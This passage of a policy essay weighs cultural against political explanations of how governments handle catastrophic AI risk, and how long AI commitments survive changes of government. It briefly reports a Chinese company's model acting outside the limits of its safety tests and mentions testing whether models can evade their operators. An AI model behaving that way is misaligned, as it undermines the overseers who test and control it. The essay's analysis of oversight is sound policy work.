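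The scales have also been weak predictors in Europe. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998), in *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France*, used Dake's questions in interviews with 1,022 people and found that outlook explained at most 6 percent of the variation in their views of 20 risks. *Truth over identity?* (2022) used data from 44,378 people in 21 European countries, Russia and Israel, and found that cultural cognition, broadly defined, explained about 4 percent of the variation in beliefs about climate change and 2 percent in policy preferences. Individual survey answers contain a lot of noise, so these figures probably understate the effect. Brenot and colleagues add that the problem may be with the questionnaire rather than the theory.

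The experiment also has a less cultural explanation. In *Science Communication, Cultural Cognition and the Pull of Epistemic Paternalism*, Davies considers the possibility that people on the left and right start with different background beliefs, which make different conclusions reasonable. Whatever kind of society they prefer, people who have heard for years that climate scientists exaggerate have some reason to doubt another climate scientist who warns of danger.

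The theory has had mixed results on AI itself. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier research that links individualism to more positive attitudes toward AI. But American Republicans and Democrats worry about AI almost equally, and which party worries more changed between 2023 and 2025, much faster than cultural outlooks should change. The parties' disagreement over foreign cooperation fits the theory better.

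In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural vs. ideological cognition, part 3*, Kahan describes cultural outlook and political ideology as two imperfect indicators of the same hidden disposition, and calls it "statistically mindless" to separate their influence by regression. He does not claim that culture is the real cause and that party merely hides it. On this view, the question of whether a voter's fear is cultural or political may have no answer.

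The question still makes sense for governments, because a population's dispositions change slowly while control of the executive can change in a day. The theory also gives little reason to think that China and America differ because of their traditions. As Brenot and colleagues emphasise, "culture" in this theory does not mean nationality, and all four outlooks usually exist within the same country.

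### What a leader can say at home

Political culture is a more promising explanation for differences between countries. Leaders have to defend their policies, and audiences in different countries may accept different kinds of proof and authority. Two governments that see the same danger could therefore choose different remedies.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology in public life, gave the best-known account of such differences in *Designs on Nature* (2005). She compared how the United States, Britain and Germany dealt with biotechnology and used the term *civic epistemology* for the established ways a society tests claims to knowledge before acting on them. Americans tend to let opposing interests dispute the evidence, often in court, and give great weight to numbers. The British rely more on experts with a record of public service, and the Germans on committees that bring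 together the main points of view.

Her account fits some of what these governments later did about AI. Britain created an institute of respected experts. American officials wanted CAISI to focus on "demonstrable" risks. The European Union, whose largest member is Germany, involved around a thousand participants in drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim also developed the idea of *sociotechnical imaginaries*, shared visions of a good future that a society expects to reach through technology and builds into its institutions. In a 2009 article they compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American state presented itself mainly as a regulator that would keep a dangerous technology contained, while the South Korean state presented nuclear power as a means of national development. A similar vision of AI might help explain why South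 Koreans were the least worried of the 25 publics in Pew's survey. Their government still co-hosted the Seoul summit, where ministers described AI's dangers in more detail than at Bletchley.

American distrust of foreign authority has clearly affected earlier agreements. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 only with 28 conditions, one of which bars samples collected by inspectors from leaving the country for analysis. Yet the United States joined, and international inspectors visit private American chemical plants. The distrust changed the terms of the agreement but did not prevent it, and a moderate version of the cultural explanation would predict roughly the same for AI.

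People in China may expect the state to direct a powerful technology and to put social order before a company's freedom, but we cannot predict from this how strict the state will be. In April 2023, Chinese regulators proposed rules that would have made companies responsible for the truth of what their generative models produced. The final rules, issued in July, required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted systems that companies did not offer to the public. Expectations of the state cannot have changed much in three months, but concern about holding back Chinese AI companies probably contributed to the looser rules.

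Jasanoff's work explains the form of a policy better than it explains how much a government will restrict its developers. But even the form can spread between very different societies. By late 2024, about a year after the Bletchley summit, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea had all created AI safety institutes similar to Britain's. Political culture may still affect whether such a body reports to a standards agency or a ministry, and whether companies challenge its findings in court.

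### What counts as losing

In the two-state game, both governments put the same value on winning and on avoiding a catastrophe. A cultural theorist can object that a model of rivalry should explain these values. With risks of 15 and 30 percent, a state holds back against a racing rival if falling behind would mean a loss of 10, but races if the loss would be 20. A society that regards defeat by a foreign civilisation as the end of its way of life could easily put the loss at 20.

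American officials have sometimes described competition with China in cultural terms. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, then director of policy planning at the State Department, called it "a fight with a really different civilization and a different ideology", as ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues record. She added that China would be the first great-power competitor that was "not Caucasian". If many of her colleagues agreed, cultural distance made a Chinese lead in AI seem worse to them than the same lead held by a more familiar rival.

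Such cultural distance probably doesn't matter much. Americans found the prospect of Soviet victory intolerable even though Russia had a Christian heritage and Marxism came from Europe. American views of China have also changed too fast for tradition to be the main cause. In Pew's surveys, about a third of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of China in 2005, and about four fifths did in 2023. China's heritage was the same in both years, but the country had become richer, more powerful and, under Xi, more openly hostile to American influence.

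Culture might also affect how bad the catastrophe itself seems. Younas argues in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) that Western writers tend to see a powerful new intelligence as a threat to human existence, while people in many other traditions treat the arrival of powerful beings as a moral test or a renewal. Confucian thinkers, for example, ask whether power fits into a harmonious order, and in many African and Indigenous American traditions, people see powerful spirits as partners in a web of obligations.

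Younas also cites the Mahdi and the Dajjal, figures who appear near the end of the world in Islamic tradition. The Dajjal is an odd choice, because believers are supposed to fear him as a great deceiver. In any case, an Islamic heritage is evidently compatible with alarm about AI, since Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates were among the first to endorse the September call for mandatory testing.

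Research on disagreement between individuals suggests that people differ more about how likely a catastrophe is than about how bad it would be. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. The AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable but differed on how fast AI would advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Values mattered much more in arguments about AI and human relationships.

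This method is weaker here because guests left more than 40 percent of their value judgements unstated, and the language models had to infer them. The guests were also mostly experts and entrepreneurs, and diplomats might disagree about other things. Still, if people with such different views of AI agree that extinction is unacceptable, that is a reason to be cautious about assuming that governments disagree about it.

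Culture could affect estimates of probability too. *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe*, by Weber and Ancker, reviews evidence that people in different countries perceive risks differently. In a 1998 study by Weber and Christopher Hsee, Chinese respondents were willing to pay more than Americans for risky investments, mainly because they saw the investments as less risky. They did not seem more tolerant of the risk they perceived.

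A cultural difference of this kind could matter for AI, but evidence can correct people's probability estimates more easily than it can change their values. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that AI experts who had never heard of some basic AI safety concepts were less worried and more likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Perhaps unworried experts don't read safety research. But if unfamiliarity with these concepts explains part of the gap in worry, a briefing could narrow it much sooner than cultural change would.

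### The same words with different meanings

Governments can sign the same text and mean different things by it. Younas examines more than 100 sets of AI principles from around the world and finds wide agreement on values such as fairness, safety and accountability. But he notes that fairness can mean equal treatment in rights-based Western ethics, social harmony in Confucian thought and divine justice in Islamic law. He regards these meanings as contributions to a shared ethics, though a sceptic could say that the agreement on fairness is little more than agreement on the word.

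The main terms in agreements on catastrophic risk have this problem too.

| Term | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A broad term under Biden; Trump's officials often prefer "security" | Protection of people's health and safety, usually alongside their fundamental rights | *Anquan*, which also means security and can include public order |
| Security | Mainly national security, such as weapons, cyberattacks and foreign access | In AI law, mainly protecting systems from attack; national security stays with member states | The same word, which can include the security of the political system |
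| Human control | In military use, a person makes or takes part in the decision | A person can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | AI stays under human control; "controllable" technology can also mean freedom from foreign suppliers |
| Political content | Federal agencies should buy models that are ideologically neutral | Rules on illegal content and on harmful manipulation | Companies must prevent content that threatens state power or "core socialist values" |

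The last row shows the greatest practical difference. Under the 2024 version of China's standard for generative AI services, a company had to keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of those it was asked. The standard's first risk category was content that violates core socialist values, including calls to overthrow the state.

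Shared language about rights can also mislead. Gabbott quotes the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, which call for respect for "human privacy, dignity, freedom and rights", and observes that China's use of surveillance against minorities falls far short of this.

Differences in meaning therefore seriously hinder cooperation, but they need not come from deep traditions. German also has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, and Germany does not test chatbots for loyalty to a party. Taiwan uses the same Chinese word for both as Beijing does, but does not require companies to protect socialist values. A ruling party's wish to stay in power explains the Chinese tests better than the language does. American usage also changed with the administration.

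Negotiators can avoid much of the problem by describing an action instead of naming a value, as Biden and Xi did in Lima for the decision to use nuclear weapons. If two governments agreed on an exact test for biological misuse, including its questions and passing score, but disagreed about what to do with a model that failed, a difference in values would become a more plausible explanation. The United States and China have not publicly agreed on such a test.

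### Has culture predicted anything?

A good explanation should sometimes predict what happens next. The most important reversal in the record was Trump's cancellation of Biden's AI order in January 2025. The Republican Party had promised this in its July 2024 platform, so anyone who expected parties to keep their promises could have predicted it if Trump won. Knowing about American individualism or suspicion of government would not have helped anyone predict the cancellation.

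Party politics did not predict everything either. Nothing in the Republican platform suggested the June 2026 order that invited the government to review models before release. Predicting it required knowing that a model like Mythos would soon appear.

A cultural theorist can fairly reply that culture is better at predicting what will stay the same. For example, someone familiar with American history could have predicted in 2023 that no president would soon give a foreign body power over American AI companies. That has held so far, but someone who studied rivalry or industrial interests would have predicted it too, so it is only weak evidence for the cultural explanation.

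### Divisions within one tradition

American Christians disagree about AI, which suggests that a shared moral tradition does not determine people's positions on it. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez drew on Christianity to ask for caution in a letter to Trump. They supported powerful AI tools that solve practical problems, but opposed machines smarter than people that nobody can control. A few months later the technology investor Peter Thiel, who is also a Christian, drew on the religion to warn against people who ask for caution. In lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, he suggested that such a figure could gain power over the whole world by promising to protect people from dangers such as AI.

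The same division affects policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. David Sacks and many technology investors had supported the moratorium, while religious and populist conservatives had campaigned against it. Most of those conservatives were worried more about children, jobs or the power of large companies than about catastrophe, so the vote is only indirect evidence. It does show that Republicans who support the same president, and often share a religion, can want opposite AI policies.

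Douglas and Wildavsky could explain this quarrel as one between hierarchists and individualists in the same coalition. That would support their theory and count against the idea that nations or religions have a single outlook. The explanation would also be political, since the result depends on which faction has more influence in Washington.

The Vatican is a better example of a tradition's influence. It has no AI industry to protect and is not competing to develop AI, so its statements are less likely to reflect those interests. According to Fudan University, the Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020 with partners including Microsoft and IBM. The text set out six principles, including transparency and accountability. By January 2024, Pope Francis wanted a binding global treaty on AI.

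Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching titled *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) reports that he appealed to the world to "disarm AI" by freeing it from military and economic competition and placing companies under stricter national and international rules. PBS News' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* reports that he denounced the "culture of power" behind the AI race. In effect, he was asking governments to value winning less. *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love* (2026), from the American bishops' conference (USCCB), quotes him as saying that regulation is not the only issue and that people must also ask who holds technological power and how they use it.

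Leo is the first pope from the United States, but his position is far from his country's. His Church's long concern with workers and the common good explains his position much better than his nationality does. But in four years the Vatican moved from principles launched with companies to a call for a binding treaty. Catholic teaching about human dignity hardly changed in that time, while the technology changed a great deal. Not all Catholic governments followed the Vatican, and Italy and Poland were absent from the September call.

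A religious tradition can therefore lead an institution to a clear position when the institution has few competing interests. A government has many, and the interests it shares with rival governments and the country's companies may matter more than those it shares with the country's bishops.

### When "culture" explains too much

So far, "culture" has meant an outlook that can differ between neighbours, a nation's way of judging evidence, the heritage of a civilisation and the meaning of a word. These meanings can lead to different predictions. Douglas and Wildavsky would expect the main divisions to fall within each country, whereas Jasanoff's comparisons lead us to look for differences between countries. A researcher who chooses between these approaches only after seeing the results can explain any result as cultural.

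Jasanoff's account is narrow enough to support testable predictions. For example, one could predict that a compulsory testing law in the United States would soon lead to lawsuits over the test methods, while one in Germany would begin with a committee of companies, unions and scientists. These predictions are about how countries would carry out a policy, which is where the evidence that political culture matters is strongest.

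### The opposite mistake

People who favour political explanations can be just as careless if they treat every stated value as a cover for self-interest, a theory that is as hard to refute as a vague appeal to culture. On that view, Xi talks about human control because China is behind, Amodei because Anthropic is ahead, and the pope because his Church wants influence.

This kind of suspicion also makes sincere offers fail along with insincere ones. Officials have to check what a government is willing to do, but they need to allow that it may be sincere.

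Some actions are also hard to explain by interest alone. Moore and Rodriguez had little to gain by warning a president they supported about a technology his advisers wanted to accelerate. Norway's prime minister could launch the September call at little risk because his country has no leading AI developer, but that does not explain why he did so when most of the governments that stayed silent had just as little to lose.

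## Whether cooperation survives a change of government

Norway's prime minister may have launched the September call out of conviction, but his successor could abandon it simply by announcing the decision. If national positions depend mainly on who governs, what rivals do and what industry wants, governments can agree on catastrophic risk sooner than a cultural explanation suggests, because they don't first have to reconcile ethical traditions such as Confucianism and Christianity. Their agreement can also end sooner, so how long it lasts depends partly on how hard it is for a new government to withdraw.

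The table ranks six kinds of commitment roughly by that trouble, starting with the least.

| Commitment | What a new government must do to undo it | Example | What happened after January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Give a different speech | Biden's warnings about AI safety | Vance put opportunity first in Paris |
| Executive order | Sign another order | Biden's order of 2023 | Trump revoked it on his first day |
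| Agency agreement | Cancel or renegotiate with each company | American testing agreements of 2024 | The Commerce Department renegotiated them and added three companies |
| Technical network | Withdraw its experts and explain this to allies | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | The members renamed it, and the United States stayed |
| Statute | Win a vote in the legislature | California's SB 53; the EU's AI Act | Federal attempts to override state laws stalled; the EU gained its enforcement powers on schedule |
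| Treaty | Notify the other members and wait | Paris climate agreement | The United States left for the second time |

Most of the record fits the ranking, but the treaty looks out of place.

### What lasted in Washington

In August 2024 the American AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. Trump's officials could have ended both with a letter to each company. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that the institute, since renamed CAISI, had renegotiated them to fit the new administration's policy and had signed similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson called the older partnerships "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations,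 some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could find out what the models could do.

The agreements probably lasted because a government with different aims could also use them. Biden's officials wanted the tests for safety, and Trump's also wanted to know how American AI compared with foreign systems. NIST says the agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition," among other things.

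However, an agreement can remain in place after a government has lost the capacity to carry it out. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of getting it in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. A government that wants less testing can get it by leaving posts empty and reports unpublished, without abolishing anything.

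The network of institutes has a similar history. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, after Trump's election but before he took office. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) hoped to begin "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". A year later the members dropped "safety" from the name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* still listed the United States among the ten members.

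The members kept working. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they met in Seoul in mid-2026 and completed their first joint guidance, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full capabilities. The guidance is useful but modest compared with the original mission. This kind of technical work may also be the most likely to survive a change of government, since few politicians campaign against it.

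Yet in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to British testers until American officials had finished with them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes this to Politico, whose source in the administration said that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Britain's institute had usually tested such models before their release. The United States thus stayed in the network while limiting what the network's coordinator could examine. Britain can still help develop testing methods, but it may have to wait for models to test.

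The United States backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Bengio confirmed that it declined to back his and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although about 30 other countries and international organisations did, including China. Backing the report would have committed the United States to very little, because the experts whom governments nominate give only technical feedback and the report endorses no policy.

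The United States stayed in the network but stopped supporting the report, even though the network required more of its members than the report required of its supporters. One likely reason is that an official who dislikes international AI safety work has to act to leave the network, but can let support for the report lapse by doing nothing when the next edition arrives. Two cases can't establish a rule, and officials may simply have objected to the report's contents.

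### Statutes in California and Europe

California's SB 53, which the legislature passed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Six months later, more states were regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

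Congress can override state AI laws, and its members have tried to do so in several ways. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have replaced them with little. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft House bill that would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, but would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would override state laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the government stop the release of an unsafe model, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

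State laws seem to have forced supporters of deregulation to offer more in return. In 2025, those who wanted to remove the laws offered little, but by 2026 they were offering federal rules. Mythos and the summer's incidents also contributed by making lawmakers more willing to regulate. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* noted on 23 September that the United States still had no formal AI legislation.

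The House draft would also move some existing commitments up the ranking. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that the draft would write existing federal AI programmes into law, which would make them harder for a later president to drop. Congress would still have to fund them.

The EU's AI Act is harder to undo than any American commitment on AI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Removing these powers would require a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments, so an election in one country cannot do it. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy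 together could not keep binding rules for these models out of the Act.

A statute protects the text of a rule better than its enforcement. The European Commission decides how hard to use its powers under the AI Act, and it has to weigh enforcement against American tariffs and European hopes for investment. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, but not its own powers over general-purpose models.

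### The odds for five governments

Suppose five governments agree to test frontier models before release, and each has a 15 percent chance of leaving in any given year, whatever the others do. The chance that all five are still members after a year is 0.85⁵, or 44 percent. The chance that exactly one leaves is 5 × 0.15 × 0.85⁴, or 39 percent, so the chance that at least four remain is 84 percent.

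Over a four-year presidential term, the chance that a particular government stays falls to 0.85⁴, or 52 percent. If nobody who leaves comes back, the prospects are:

| The agreement continues as long as | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| all five remain | 44% | 4% |
| at least four remain | 84% | 22% |
| at least three remain | 97% | 54% |

Each government in this example is fairly reliable, but an agreement that needs all of them will almost certainly fail within four years. Negotiators should therefore write terms that still work after a member leaves. For instance, they could let the agreement continue with any three members and keep the testing laboratory and its data in more than one country.

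Exits are unlikely to be independent, though. A trade war, a financial crisis or pressure from Washington could push several governments out of the agreement in the same year. If such a shock came in one year out of five and raised each government's chance of leaving to 55 percent, and the chance was 5 percent in other years, the average would still be 15 percent. The chance that all five remain after a year would rise to 62 percent, because most years are calm, but the chance that three or more leave together would rise from 3 percent to 12 percent. Insurance against a single exit would then be worth less, and the agreement would need some protection against several governments leaving at once.

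Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement on the same day, which suggests that some governments act together. Shared alarm can also keep governments cooperating. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, gave every government a reason for more testing at about the same time.

The calculation's greatest weakness as a guide to AI is that it also counts every member equally. Hardly any frontier developers would escape testing if Australia left a testing agreement, but most would if the United States left, and China would then have a stronger reason to race. However many other countries join, an agreement that needs both leading powers has a 72 percent chance of keeping them for one year and 27 percent for four.

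Other governments could still do something useful without the United States. American companies want European customers, so European rules can apply to American models once they go on sale in Europe. The rules have less effect if a company keeps its best models for internal use.

### Whether a treaty would hold

No treaty limits frontier AI models, so evidence about the most binding form of cooperation has to come from agreements on other subjects. An American president can make a binding international agreement as a treaty, which needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, or as an executive agreement. Most executive agreements rest on authority that Congress has given by simple majority, usually in advance.

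In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko followed 7,966 American agreements from 1982 to 2012 to compare how long treaties and executive agreements stayed in force. For a typical agreement, the estimated chance of ending within that period was 15 percent if it was a treaty and 50 percent if it was an executive agreement. The gap remained after Nyarko allowed for the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate.

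Nyarko argues that a treaty takes more political effort, so only a president who means to keep a promise will seek one. The gap was slightly wider when the president had little support in the Senate and a treaty was harder to get, which fits this explanation, though Nyarko calls that evidence preliminary. If the explanation is right, the treaty form is partly a sign of commitment and not its cause, and pushing a half-hearted president into a treaty would improve durability by less than this gap. Presidents use treaties for only about 1 percent of defence agreements, so a security agreement on AI would normally take the weaker form.

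Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, makes the more basic objection that many agreements end because governments designed them to. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas, had a limited term because Brazil wanted to lock in its large share while African producers expected to grow. Governments renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Nyarko's method would count each expired agreement as a failure, although cooperation went on for decades. Koremenos also points out that a government may happily join a permanent treaty that requires almost nothing of it.

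Koremenos found that limited terms are more common where the future is uncertain, and AI's future is especially uncertain. A list of dangerous capabilities from 2023 would already be out of date. But a renewal date also makes it easy for a hostile government to leave quietly, as the American silence on the safety report showed. Negotiators could reduce that problem by making the duty to test permanent and letting only the technical list expire every two years, so that a government that wanted to leave would have to say so.

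The Paris climate agreement is the best-known test of whether cooperation survives a change of American government. Obama joined in 2016 without seeking the Senate's approval. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave, but under the agreement no member could give notice in its first three years, and an exit took effect a year after notice. The United States did not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost, and Biden brought it back in February 2021. Trump ordered a second exit on his first day in 2025. The three-year bar had expired, so that exit took effect in January 2026.

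The waiting period for leaving the Paris Agreement kept the United States in for nearly all of Trump's first term but only a year of his second. An AI agreement could require four years' notice instead of one, but a president could stop testing models long before the notice ran out, just as Trump weakened American climate rules while the country was still a member. The other members stayed after the first American exit, which is encouraging for agreements that can work without their largest member. It is less encouraging for AI, because the United States produces a much larger share of the world's frontier models than of its carbon dioxide.

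The Senate's consent probably wouldn't have helped much. The Senate approved the parent UN climate convention in 1992, and Trump ordered withdrawal from it in January 2026. Presidents had already withdrawn from two arms control treaties that the Senate had approved, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. In practice, an American president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress but needs Congress to repeal a law. For the United States, the statute therefore ranks above the treaty.

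Congress can back a treaty with a statute. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or a new act of Congress, though no court has ruled on whether that law would bind a president who tried to leave. A treaty requiring companies to test frontier AI models would be safer if Congress also wrote that requirement into American law, because companies would still have to test their models after a president left the treaty.

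### Safety on parallel tracks

Another approach is to depend less on agreements. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in July, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks from its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does. Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now and would treat one as a bonus. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, which supports Sheehan's judgement.

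The two countries would still talk about how to make AI safer, for example by comparing ways to test whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operators. Sheehan suggests sharing techniques that add far more safety than capability, to avoid helping a rival build dangerous models. A method that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. Americans could also learn from China's system of registering and testing models, without copying its controls on speech.

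They would also learn what the other side was doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions tend to assume there are none, which gives them a reason to cut their own. The exchange of incident reports that Washington and Beijing are discussing would serve the same purpose. Sheehan does not expect officials to believe each other's promises, but after several days of technical discussion, a specialist can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger.

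This plan has an advantage over a treaty that needs both countries. If each government has an 85 percent chance of keeping up its safety work for a year, there is a 72 percent chance that both will and a 98 percent chance that at least one will. China also has its own reason to act. In 2026, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI was among those that acted outside the limits of their safety tests, according to the German Marshall Fund.

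The plan's first weakness is that it protects American safety work from changes in Chinese policy but not from changes in American policy. Biden said he was acting in the national interest when he issued the 2023 order, and Trump said the same when he revoked it. Under this plan, a government that thinks testing slows growth will do less of it without breaking any commitment.

Parallel action also covers only precautions that a country would take anyway. Keeping a model from escaping a laboratory is worth doing even if the rival is careless, but if a country delays a powerful model for a year, the rival may use that year to get ahead. This is the stag hunt again, and parallel action cannot solve it without some assurance that the other state will also hold back. Knowing that Chinese scientists understand a danger does not provide that assurance.

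Sheehan also opposes loosening chip controls in exchange for more safety measures from China, arguing that a government that treats safety as a concession will carry them out half-heartedly. That is probably true of research, which needs people who want it to succeed. The argument is less persuasive for a limit that inspectors can check, because a government can comply without wanting to, as the Soviet Union could when it destroyed its missiles.

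Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough. I think it is the best starting point available to two governments that cannot yet make binding promises, partly because a later treaty would need the same tests they compare.

### When a reversal brings stricter rules

A change of government can also make policy stricter. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalize some of today's AI. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

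Neither ban is likely to become law soon. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but had no quick path to a law, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. But American policy has reversed twice, and a third reversal, toward a pause, is easy to imagine.

Such a ban would bind only American developers, so opponents would say it would give China the lead. It would also show restraint more credibly than a speech, though Beijing might still use the time to catch up.

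Durability could be a drawback if delegates wrote today's voluntary American practice into a lasting agreement, because it might prevent a later government from adopting stricter policy. They can avoid this by setting a minimum and letting members exceed it, as governments did in the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The June House draft would instead set a maximum for the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If the group is right and the bill passes, California could not fill the gap with its own laws for three years, even after another attack like the one on Hugging Face.
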